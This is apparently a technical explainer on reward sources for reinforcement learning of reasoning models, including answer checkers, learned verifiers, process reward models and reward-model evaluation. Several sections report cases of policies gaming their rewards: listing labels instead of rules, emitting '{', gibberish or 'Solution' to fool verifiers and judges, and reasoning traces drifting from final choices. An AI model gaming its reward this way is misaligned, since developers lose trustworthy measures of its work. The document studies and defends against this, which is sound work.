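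Policies can also exploit answer checkers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the label of each train, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". A checker that tests only whether an answer reproduces the labels accepts this list, although it contains no general rule.

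To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same output again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails. Models in the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which were trained by reinforcement learning with answer checkers, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. The lists were more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

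Those model families differ in many ways besides their rewards, so a training experiment provides better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, changing only the checker. With the simple checker, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept widening. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but it suggests that a developer can sometimes remove an exploit by writing a better rule, without a learned model.

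Multiple-choice questions leave more room for this trick than mathematics problems with numerical answers, where the policy has to produce the number. DeepSeek's science problems have four to eight options, so a blind guess earns full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Asking for the answer without listing options removes most of these lucky rewards.

### Answers with many equivalent forms

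Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often answer checkers fail on mathematics. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four common training sets and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the reference answer. Human annotators agreed closely with these labels. They then tested three widely used checkers on the answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets.

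Checkers rejected correct answers more often when a stronger model wrote them, because strong models solve problems whose answers are longer and more varied. The problem was worse outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, one of the best checkers accepted only 47% of correct answers.

A hybrid verifier can recover some of these answers. Huang and colleagues ran the answer checker first and passed only the rejected answers to a small language model, which compared them with the reference answer. On the fixed test, this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points and kept precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) above 98%.

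The gain carried over to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, without SFT, and reported the best checkpoint from each run. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with the checker alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. On the science questions, where the checker missed more correct answers, the hybrid's advantage was 3.6 points. The hybrid added about 26% to the training time.

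They then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning its language model to verify answers. On the answers that the checker had rejected, the fine-tuned model was better in both respects:

| Language model in the hybrid | Precision on rejected answers | Correct answers recovered | Average accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (checker alone) | – | – | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
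| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

Training with the more accurate verifier produced the worse policy. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same rollouts fell, so a trial run of 300 iterations would have missed the problem. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. Running the answer checker first did not prevent this, because the checker rejects these outputs and then passes them to the verifier.

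Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time and answers that began with an assurance that they were correct 35% of the time. The original model accepted them 23.6% and 21.7% of the time, even though no policy had exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter policy was too weak to discover how to fool it. If so, a verifier that is not exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger policy.

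Verifiers that output a verdict directly resisted these attacks much better than those that write out their reasoning first. On a representative set of attacks, xVerify-3B, which gives direct verdicts, accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers of any kind. When it served as the learned part of the reward in another run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which direct-verdict models don't produce.

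The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the opposite preference. Their technical report (January 2025) compares two models that judge a response against a reference answer, each trained on about 800,000 examples. One gave a score directly and was right in about 84.4% of manual spot checks. The other reasoned step by step before its verdict and was right in 98.5%, so the team used it for reinforcement learning. (The report calls both of them reward models. Since they see the reference answer, they are learned verifiers in the terms used here.)

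The two results measure different things. Spot checks on ordinary responses test whether a verifier can recognize that $a^2 - 4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$ are the same answer, and reasoning helps with that. They do not test what happens when a policy learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A developer should measure both, and xVerify-3B suggests that a direct-verdict model can do reasonably well on each. On the answers that the checker had rejected, its precision was 90% and it recovered 78% of the correct ones.

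General-purpose models are risky judges without further training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the reference answer but still rewarded responses such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

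Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. On a dataset covering many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted these responses 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. Specialized verifiers did better overall, but one accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. These results cast doubt on the DeepSeek supplement's claim that using a language model to compare answers with a reference is robust against reward hacking when the answers are short.

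They also differ from the results of Huang and colleagues, whose attacks fooled the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, only 1.2% of the time on average. Larger judges generally did better in Huang and colleagues' tests, while Zhao and colleagues found them often more vulnerable. The prompt may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the problem and showed only the reference and the response, and Huang and colleagues mention adding the problem only for verifiers trained for the task. A judge that sees the problem may solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference and approve the response because of that match. An attack rate applies to a model together with its prompt, so a developer has to test the exact combination that will give the rewards.

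Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help, but retraining it did. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses to 160,000 ordinary verification examples. Each added response was cut off after its first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B", and labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, which were not in the training data, and the 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers.

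### Checking claims inside the reasoning

None of these methods checks how the policy reached its answer. A PRM can, and for some tasks a program can also check parts of the reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this verifiable process supervision and tests it mainly on chess, where a chess engine can supply the true value of each claim.

The method depends on SFT. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces with a fixed layout: for each candidate move, the trace states what the move captures, how play would continue and the chance of winning. The fixed layout lets simple pattern matching extract the claims during reinforcement learning. A program compares each kind of claim with the engine's analysis and gives it a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

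$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ shift towards the kinds of claim that the policy still handles badly. If $\mu_k$ is the recent average score for claims of kind $k$, then $w_k$ is proportional to $\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)$, with a minimum so that no kind drops out. For two kinds with averages of 0.9 and 0.5, and $T = 0.2$, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88.

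The results for Qwen3-8B show what a correctness-only reward can do to the reasoning:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rates | Final move is the one rated highest in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO on correct moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO with checked claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

The model found the best move equally often with both kinds of reinforcement learning. But when only correctness was rewarded, its stated win rates were less accurate than after SFT, and in more than a quarter of positions it played a move that its own analysis had not rated highest. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K, where correctness-only training improved the answers but made the arithmetic in the steps worse.

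Checking claims therefore improved the reasoning but not the answers. It is worth doing if people will read the traces or train other models on them, but much less worthwhile if only the final answer matters.

A program also catches only what its developer thought to check. In the 16/64 example, the policy cancels the 6s and writes 16/64 = 1/4. That equation is true, so an arithmetic check would pass the invalid step. The program could catch the mistake if the layout required the policy to write the number it divides the top and bottom by. Most free-form reasoning has no such layout, so a trained PRM has the advantage there.

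### Proofs and other work without a short answer

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine. If the policy writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so an answer checker can again supply the reward. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has to be read and judged by a person or a learned model.

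*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), also from DeepSeek, uses a trained model as that reader. The verifier receives a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on proofs that experts had scored. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier receives a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$.

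A verifier can still get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but citing a flaw that is not there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in an analysis are real and justify the score. Experts supplied its training labels too. Adding its judgement to the verifier's reward raised the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

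The verifier then became the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy must also assess its own proof in the verifier's format, and its reward is

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}.$$

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. When the policy cannot solve a problem, it therefore earns a higher reward for identifying the flaw in its proof than for rating the proof as perfect.

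As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeek produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier confirm any flaws it reported. This process fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation at test time.

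The example shows that a learned reward can support reinforcement learning at the highest level of competition mathematics if the developer keeps checking and retraining it. DeepSeek had avoided this work for R1. The system is far larger than the models in most controlled studies, and its results do not separate the effect of the verifier from that of the base model or the extra computation at test time.

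Another option suits questions that have a long reference answer but no practical way to compare responses with it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, reward a thinking trace if it makes the reference answer more probable under the policy itself, without using a judge. After the policy writes a trace, the training software measures the probability of each token of the reference answer given that trace. The reward is the improvement over having no trace.

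How the method combines the token probabilities matters. Suppose a three-token reference answer has probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.02 without a trace, and 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50 with a useful one. The ordinary average rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, because the two easy tokens dominate it, while the geometric mean rises from 0.27 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues report that using the ordinary average can make the policy collapse into writing empty or trivial traces, and they prefer the geometric mean or weights that favour difficult tokens. On base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, their method did better than SFT and earlier methods without a verifier. It still needs a good reference, and a trace that leads to a different but equally valid answer may receive little reward.

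For creative writing and open-ended advice, even a reference answer may not help much. The remaining choices are preference reward models, like the ones DeepSeek used for 400 training steps, and judge models that follow a written list of criteria.

### Matching the reward to the task

Recent open-weight models mix these sources by task. The DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report (December 2025) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge model with criteria written for each prompt for general tasks. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, sorts rewards by the evidence behind them. Answer checks and program execution rest on the strongest evidence. Learned reward models and judges apply human criteria, and some newer methods reward a policy for its own confidence or for agreement among its rollouts. Yang and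 colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

A developer can apply the same principle by starting with the firmest evidence the task allows and adding a learned model only to fix a measured problem. Before training, they should score a few hundred correct answers in varied formats to find false negatives, and a set of blank, truncated and meaningless responses to find false positives. During training, a stronger independent judge should regularly score a sample of rollouts. If the reward rises while the judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting the reward.

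| Task | Reward source to try first | Main weakness | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number, or code with tests | Answer checker | Shortcuts that satisfy the rule | Tighten the rule if rollouts pass without doing the task |
| Answers with many equivalent forms | Answer checker, then a direct-verdict learned verifier for rejected answers | Fake answers that fool the verifier | Retrain the verifier on the fakes, or return to the checker alone |
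| Exact answer, and readable reasoning with claims a program can test | Answer checker plus rule-checked claims | Mistakes that the rules do not cover | Add a PRM if important mistakes get through |
| Exact answer, and free-form reasoning that matters | Answer checker plus a reward model in a composite reward | Step scores that the policy can inflate | Drop the reward model if accuracy falls while its scores rise |
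| Proof in a formal language | Proof-checking program | Too few successful rollouts | Use easier problems or more SFT |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Learned proof verifier, with expert checks on its analyses | High cost, and flaws the verifier misses | Retrain it as the policy improves |
| Long reference answer with no reliable comparison | Probability of the reference answer after the trace | Valid answers that differ from the reference | Use a judge with written criteria if many good answers differ |
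| Open-ended writing or advice | Preference reward model or judge with written criteria, for a short run | Responses that please the model but not people | Stop when human ratings or reasoning benchmarks start to fall |

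## Training and testing a reward model for reasoning

A reward model learns to predict whatever its training labels measure. The labels that are easiest to collect measure whether a solution reaches the right answer, not whether its reasoning is sound. Developers therefore have to choose labels carefully and test the reward model in a way that predicts its effect on a policy. The usual test measures how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one, which alone is a poor predictor of that effect.

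### Labels for whole solutions

ORM labels cost little when problems have known answers. The developer samples several solutions to each problem, checks the final answers, and labels each solution 1 or 0. If the label is $y$ and the model's predicted probability of correctness is $r$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\left[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\right].$$

When an outcome reward model (ORM) gives a solution a 0.9 probability of being correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common variant in which the ORM makes this prediction at every token, and each token gets the label of the whole solution.

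A solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s gets a label of 1 because its answer is right. Such false positives train the outcome reward model (ORM) to give high scores to some bad reasoning, but developers have still trained useful ORMs.

Some ORMs learn from comparisons or ratings instead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for a pair of solutions as $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the preferred solution's score, $r^-$ is the other's, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 5 and 3 fit the data as well as 2 and 0, and a single score has no fixed meaning. Ratings on an absolute scale avoid this problem. Training then minimizes the squared error between the model's score and the rating.

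### Human labels for steps

The most direct way to get labels for a PRM is to have people read solutions and mark each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares step labels with whole-solution labels on the same sets of solutions, using a large PRM in place of human labellers. One series of reward models was trained on the large PRM's step labels, one on its whole-solution labels, and one on labels from checking final answers. Each model then picked the best of 500 solutions to each test problem.

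The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Training on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than training on answer checks. The large PRM can reject a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, so part of the advantage of step labels over answer checking probably comes from removing false positives rather than from the finer detail.

Human labels are expensive, especially for hard problems that only experts can follow. They also cover only the solutions that annotators read. For example, PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, contains solutions from GPT-4, which differ from those a small open model produces.

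### Monte Carlo labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with repeated sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and had another model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

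The table shows how this works with eight continuations (the counts are invented).

| Solution so far | Is the last step valid? | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64: halve both numbers to get 8/32 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 16/64: cancel the 6s to get 1/4 | No | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 13/39: cancel the 3s to get 1/9 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Hard competition problem: a correct first step | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

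The invalid cancellation in 16/64 gets a higher soft label than the valid halving because it leaves no steps for the completer to get wrong. In the third row, one continuation started over and reached the correct answer, which was enough for a hard label of 1. In the last row, the step is valid, but the completer is too weak to finish the solution. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a valid step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time.

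More continuations make soft labels more precise but can make hard labels worse. If the completer recovers from a bad step one time in ten, that step gets a hard label of 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations and 57% with eight. When Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. PRMs trained on hard labels still performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

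The labels also depend on the completer. Larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and a completer whose training data excluded the problems the 160 steps came from did markedly worse. Label accuracy is therefore likely to be below 86% on problems that are new to the completer.

Sampling costs less than expert labour but still takes a lot of compute. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled eight continuations for each step of about 440,000 solutions. If each solution had five steps, that would be nearly 18 million continuations.

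In Liu and colleagues' terms, Monte Carlo labels measure a step's value (its expected contribution to a right answer) rather than its correctness. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls PRMs trained on these labels "outcome-driven" because their step scores still depend on the final answer.

The difference is large when the task is to find mistakes. ProcessBench is a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A model's F1 score on it balances its accuracy on flawed solutions against its accuracy on sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on human labels from PRM800K scores 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data scores 28.9. On the hardest problems, the scores are 44.3 and 7.7.

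Yet when Wang, Li and colleagues used PRMs to choose among many solutions to MATH problems, training on their Monte Carlo labels gave better results than training on PRM800K. The labelling method may not explain the difference, because their dataset was also four times as large and came from models more like the one they tested. But the result is consistent with what the labels measure. Choosing a solution requires estimating whether its answer is right, which is what Monte Carlo labels are based on, whereas finding a mistake requires judging the step itself.

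### Reward models that write a critique

A generative reward model writes a critique of the solution and then gives a verdict. To get a score, the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the end of the critique, and often averages over several critiques. If three critiques of one solution give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.6.

To train such a model, developers commonly sample example critiques from a strong reasoning model and keep those whose verdicts match the known labels. For *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the longest critique with the right verdict for each example, to teach thorough checking. After SFT on these critiques, they trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only the accuracy of its verdict. With 6,000 training examples, the model beat a conventional reward model by 8% on RM-Bench, a reasoning-heavy test of reward models.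 Each verdict compares two responses, so comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 critiques.

Fan and colleagues found that training a model to judge whole solutions can also improve its judgements of individual steps. In their method, TIPS, the model reasons about a solution, labels every step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels receive no direct reward, but GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole critique, so it reinforces careful checking when that checking leads to a correct prediction.

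Training on only 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a much larger PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and a stronger model's judgements. The critique was essential. When Fan and colleagues had a related model output its labels without reasoning first, its step judgements improved by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it reasoned first.

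They also derive a lower bound on how much the critique must reveal about the steps. Let $R$ be the model's internal representation of the solution before it reasons, $Z$ the critique, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $P_e$ the error rate of the model's verdicts. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information in the critique about the step labels, in bits. The right side has the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the uncertainty that corresponds to the error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the last term is 0.2 bits, the critique must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps. Solutions like the 16/64 one, where a bad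 step leads to a right answer, increase the last term and weaken the bound. The bound applies to the critique's information as a whole, so it does not ensure that each step label in the output is accurate.

TIPS had two limitations in testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to predict outcomes well, but its judgements of individual steps got worse after an early peak, probably because it had learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the critiques start to get shorter. Despite the 25-point gain on ProcessBench, training also barely improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ability to pick the best of eight solutions, with average accuracy rising from 72.8% to 73.3%.

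### How ReasonFlux-PRM is built

The labels described so far mostly come from orderly solutions. Zou and colleagues designed ReasonFlux-PRM for the thinking traces that models produce before their final responses, after testing how existing PRMs handle such traces. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on 1,000 problems. The two models' scores overlapped heavily on the thinking traces and less on the final responses.

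They also used PRMs to select 1,000 SFT examples from 59,000. On MATH500, selection with the 72-billion-parameter PRM gave 77.0% when it scored the traces and 77.8% when it scored the responses, while human selection gave 78.8%. Each of these scores is only four or five problems from the next. The stronger evidence against PRM selection is that two of the smaller PRMs did worse than random selection on AIME24, and one of them did so on all four benchmarks.

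Zou and colleagues put the problem down to the mismatch described earlier: these PRMs learned from final responses, which rarely contain false starts.

ReasonFlux-PRM starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its training data comes from OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of problems with thinking traces and responses from DeepSeek-R1. Each thinking step $s_t$ gets three scores:

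- The alignment score measures how close the step is in meaning to the corresponding step $a_t$ of the final response. An encoder $\Phi$ turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $\text{sim}(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t))$.
- The quality score is a judgement by a strong model, such as GPT-4o, of whether the step is logically sound and makes progress. This protects useful steps that have no close match in the response.
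- The coherence score measures how well the step follows from the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces:

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of unrelated steps and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

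The alignment score assumes that the trace and the response have the same number of steps in matching order, which is often untrue of real traces. For example, if the first five steps of a trace follow a failed approach, they have no natural counterparts in the response.

A softmax then combines the three scores:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_t^k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(r_t^k)}{\sum_j \exp(r_t^j)}.$$

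This gives the highest score the largest weight, so a step can do well overall despite failing on one measure. Suppose the step that cancels the 6s scores 0.95 for alignment because the response repeats it, 0.10 for quality because the judge model marks it as invalid, and 0.80 for coherence. The weights are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the quality score, the only one that detects the mistake, gets the least weight. The combined score is 0.73, compared with 0.62 for a plain average.

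The temperature $\tau$ also affects the coherence score. Suppose a step has a similarity of 0.8 to its predecessor, and four unrelated steps each have a similarity of 0.2. The coherence score is −0.19 when $\tau = 0.5$ and 4.61 when $\tau = 0.1$. Since the alignment score cannot exceed 1, coherence could dominate the total at a low temperature.

The target for the overall score, $r^{\text{final}}$, is the success rate in the strategy test described earlier, in which GPT-4o extracts the strategy and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes five attempts to follow it. This applies the Monte Carlo idea to a whole strategy. Five attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 60%, the target has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

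The PRM learns both kinds of target together by minimizing

$$L = \lambda_{\text{step}} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\hat r_t - r_t^{\text{step}}\right)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}} \left(\hat r_{\text{final}} - r^{\text{final}}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the PRM's score for thinking step $t$, $\hat r_{\text{final}}$ is its overall score, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. The PRM reads the final response when it scores a thinking step, so it can only score a rollout after the policy has finished it.

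The size of the training set is unclear. Zou and colleagues describe 10,000 curated trace-response pairs in the main text, but in the appendix they describe sampling 1,000 examples at random, computing their step and overall targets, and training on them for three epochs. Anyone reproducing the model would need to know which figure is right, since the cost of the GPT-4o labels differs about tenfold between them.

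The trained 7-billion-parameter PRM's scores clearly separate DeepSeek-R1's outputs from Gemini's. This is weak evidence that the PRM scores quality accurately, because it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and may just give higher scores to a familiar style. Its effects on SFT and reinforcement learning, covered in a later section, are a better test.

### Why accurate ranking is not enough

Most tests of reward models measure ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher score. Ranking accuracy has not reliably predicted how good the trained policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse policies.

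Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to *RewardBench*, from new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on *RewardBench*, and the scores correlate well with performance in use. The correlation is strongest for best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning with PPO, reward models built on a different base model from the policy's did worse than expected from their scores. Developers are therefore safer repeating a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model than downloading the top-ranked reward model.

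Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why ranking and training can come apart. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect ranking is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. The relevant measure is the reward variance over answers that the policy is likely to give:

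$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose one reward model scores a right answer 0.9 and three wrong answers 0.1 each, while another scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong ones 0.50. Both rank the right answer first, but the first model's scores have 6,400 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, or longer. This lower bound is about 19 times as high for the second model.

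They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B on general chat prompts, using a strong reward model instead of human judgement as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which brought the scores closer together without changing their ranking. They normalized all six to the same scale. The table shows four of them.

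| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than the true reward. Over longer runs, the gains from trained models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking, so accuracy still matters. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come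 from only a few reward models, one of them made to have low variance, so their exact values are not very informative.

The table also shows that a public benchmark can be misleading because it consists of other models' answers. Of the three trained reward models shown, the one trained only on such answers does best on the benchmark but is the least accurate on the answers it will have to score during reinforcement learning. The best reward model can also depend on the starting policy, as Razin and colleagues found when they used four public reward models to train several policies.

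GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes some of the slowness but also magnifies errors. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, right answers score 0.02 higher than wrong ones on average, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Correctness then accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the scores, so the advantages are mostly noise.

A reward model can also become outdated as the policy improves. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a PRM and used it to choose among 256 sampled answers to each MATH500 problem. Before reinforcement learning, the PRM's choices were correct 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After they trained the policy with the PRM, the majority vote was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the PRM.

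### Long solutions and subjects outside mathematics

A PRM that works on short mathematics solutions may fail on longer ones or in other subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained ORMs and PRMs in two forms, one that outputs a score directly and one that writes a critique first. They used the same base models for each form, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested the reward models on mathematics and then on 14 subjects including law and health.

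In mathematics, the direct PRM chose better answers than the direct ORM, as earlier work had found, and both generative models did better still. Across the 14 subjects, the direct PRM and ORM performed about equally well, the generative PRM did worse, and the generative ORM did best overall.

Solution length is part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues used a solution's lowest step score as its overall score, so wrongly marking down a single step could give a good solution a low score. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a sound 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error (on a log scale) grows at least linearly with the number of steps, while an ORM's stays within a fixed bound.

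PRM training also commonly stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. A PRM trained this way tends to reject solutions that contain a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of cases have a wrong step and a right answer. PRMs did particularly badly at predicting the outcome of these cases, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues treat these cases as recoveries, but their definition also covers solutions like the 16/64 one, where the mistake is never corrected and the developer wants a low score. A useful PRM for thinking traces has to distinguish corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones.

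Outside mathematics, the step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B because expert labels would have cost too much. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted step labels in mathematics, the direct PRM performed much worse. The generative PRM was robust to the corrupted labels, but it was trained mostly on short solutions and then used to judge long ones. Its training kept only critiques that matched every step label up to the first mistake, and critiques of long solutions seldom did.

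TIPS has no such filter because it needs only outcome labels, which may be why Fan and colleagues' generative PRM did so well. Comparing the two studies does not show whether this is the reason, because Lee and colleagues trained all their reward models by SFT and tested them on different tasks. Generating critiques also made the generative ORM take about 114 times as long per solution as the direct models, a serious drawback when a run has hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

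Lee and colleagues tested reward models only for selecting finished answers. Liu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that PRMs often select answers better than ORMs do, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy can exploit noisy step scores.

### Tests to run before reinforcement learning

No public benchmark covers all of these issues, but a developer can check for most of them in a day or so with a few hundred problems that neither the policy nor the reward model has trained on.

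1. **Rollouts from the actual SFT checkpoint.** Sample eight answers per problem, with the prompt, temperature and length limit planned for reinforcement learning. For each problem with both right and wrong answers, measure how often the reward model scores a right one above a wrong one. Compare answers only within a problem, as GRPO does, and report short and long answers separately.
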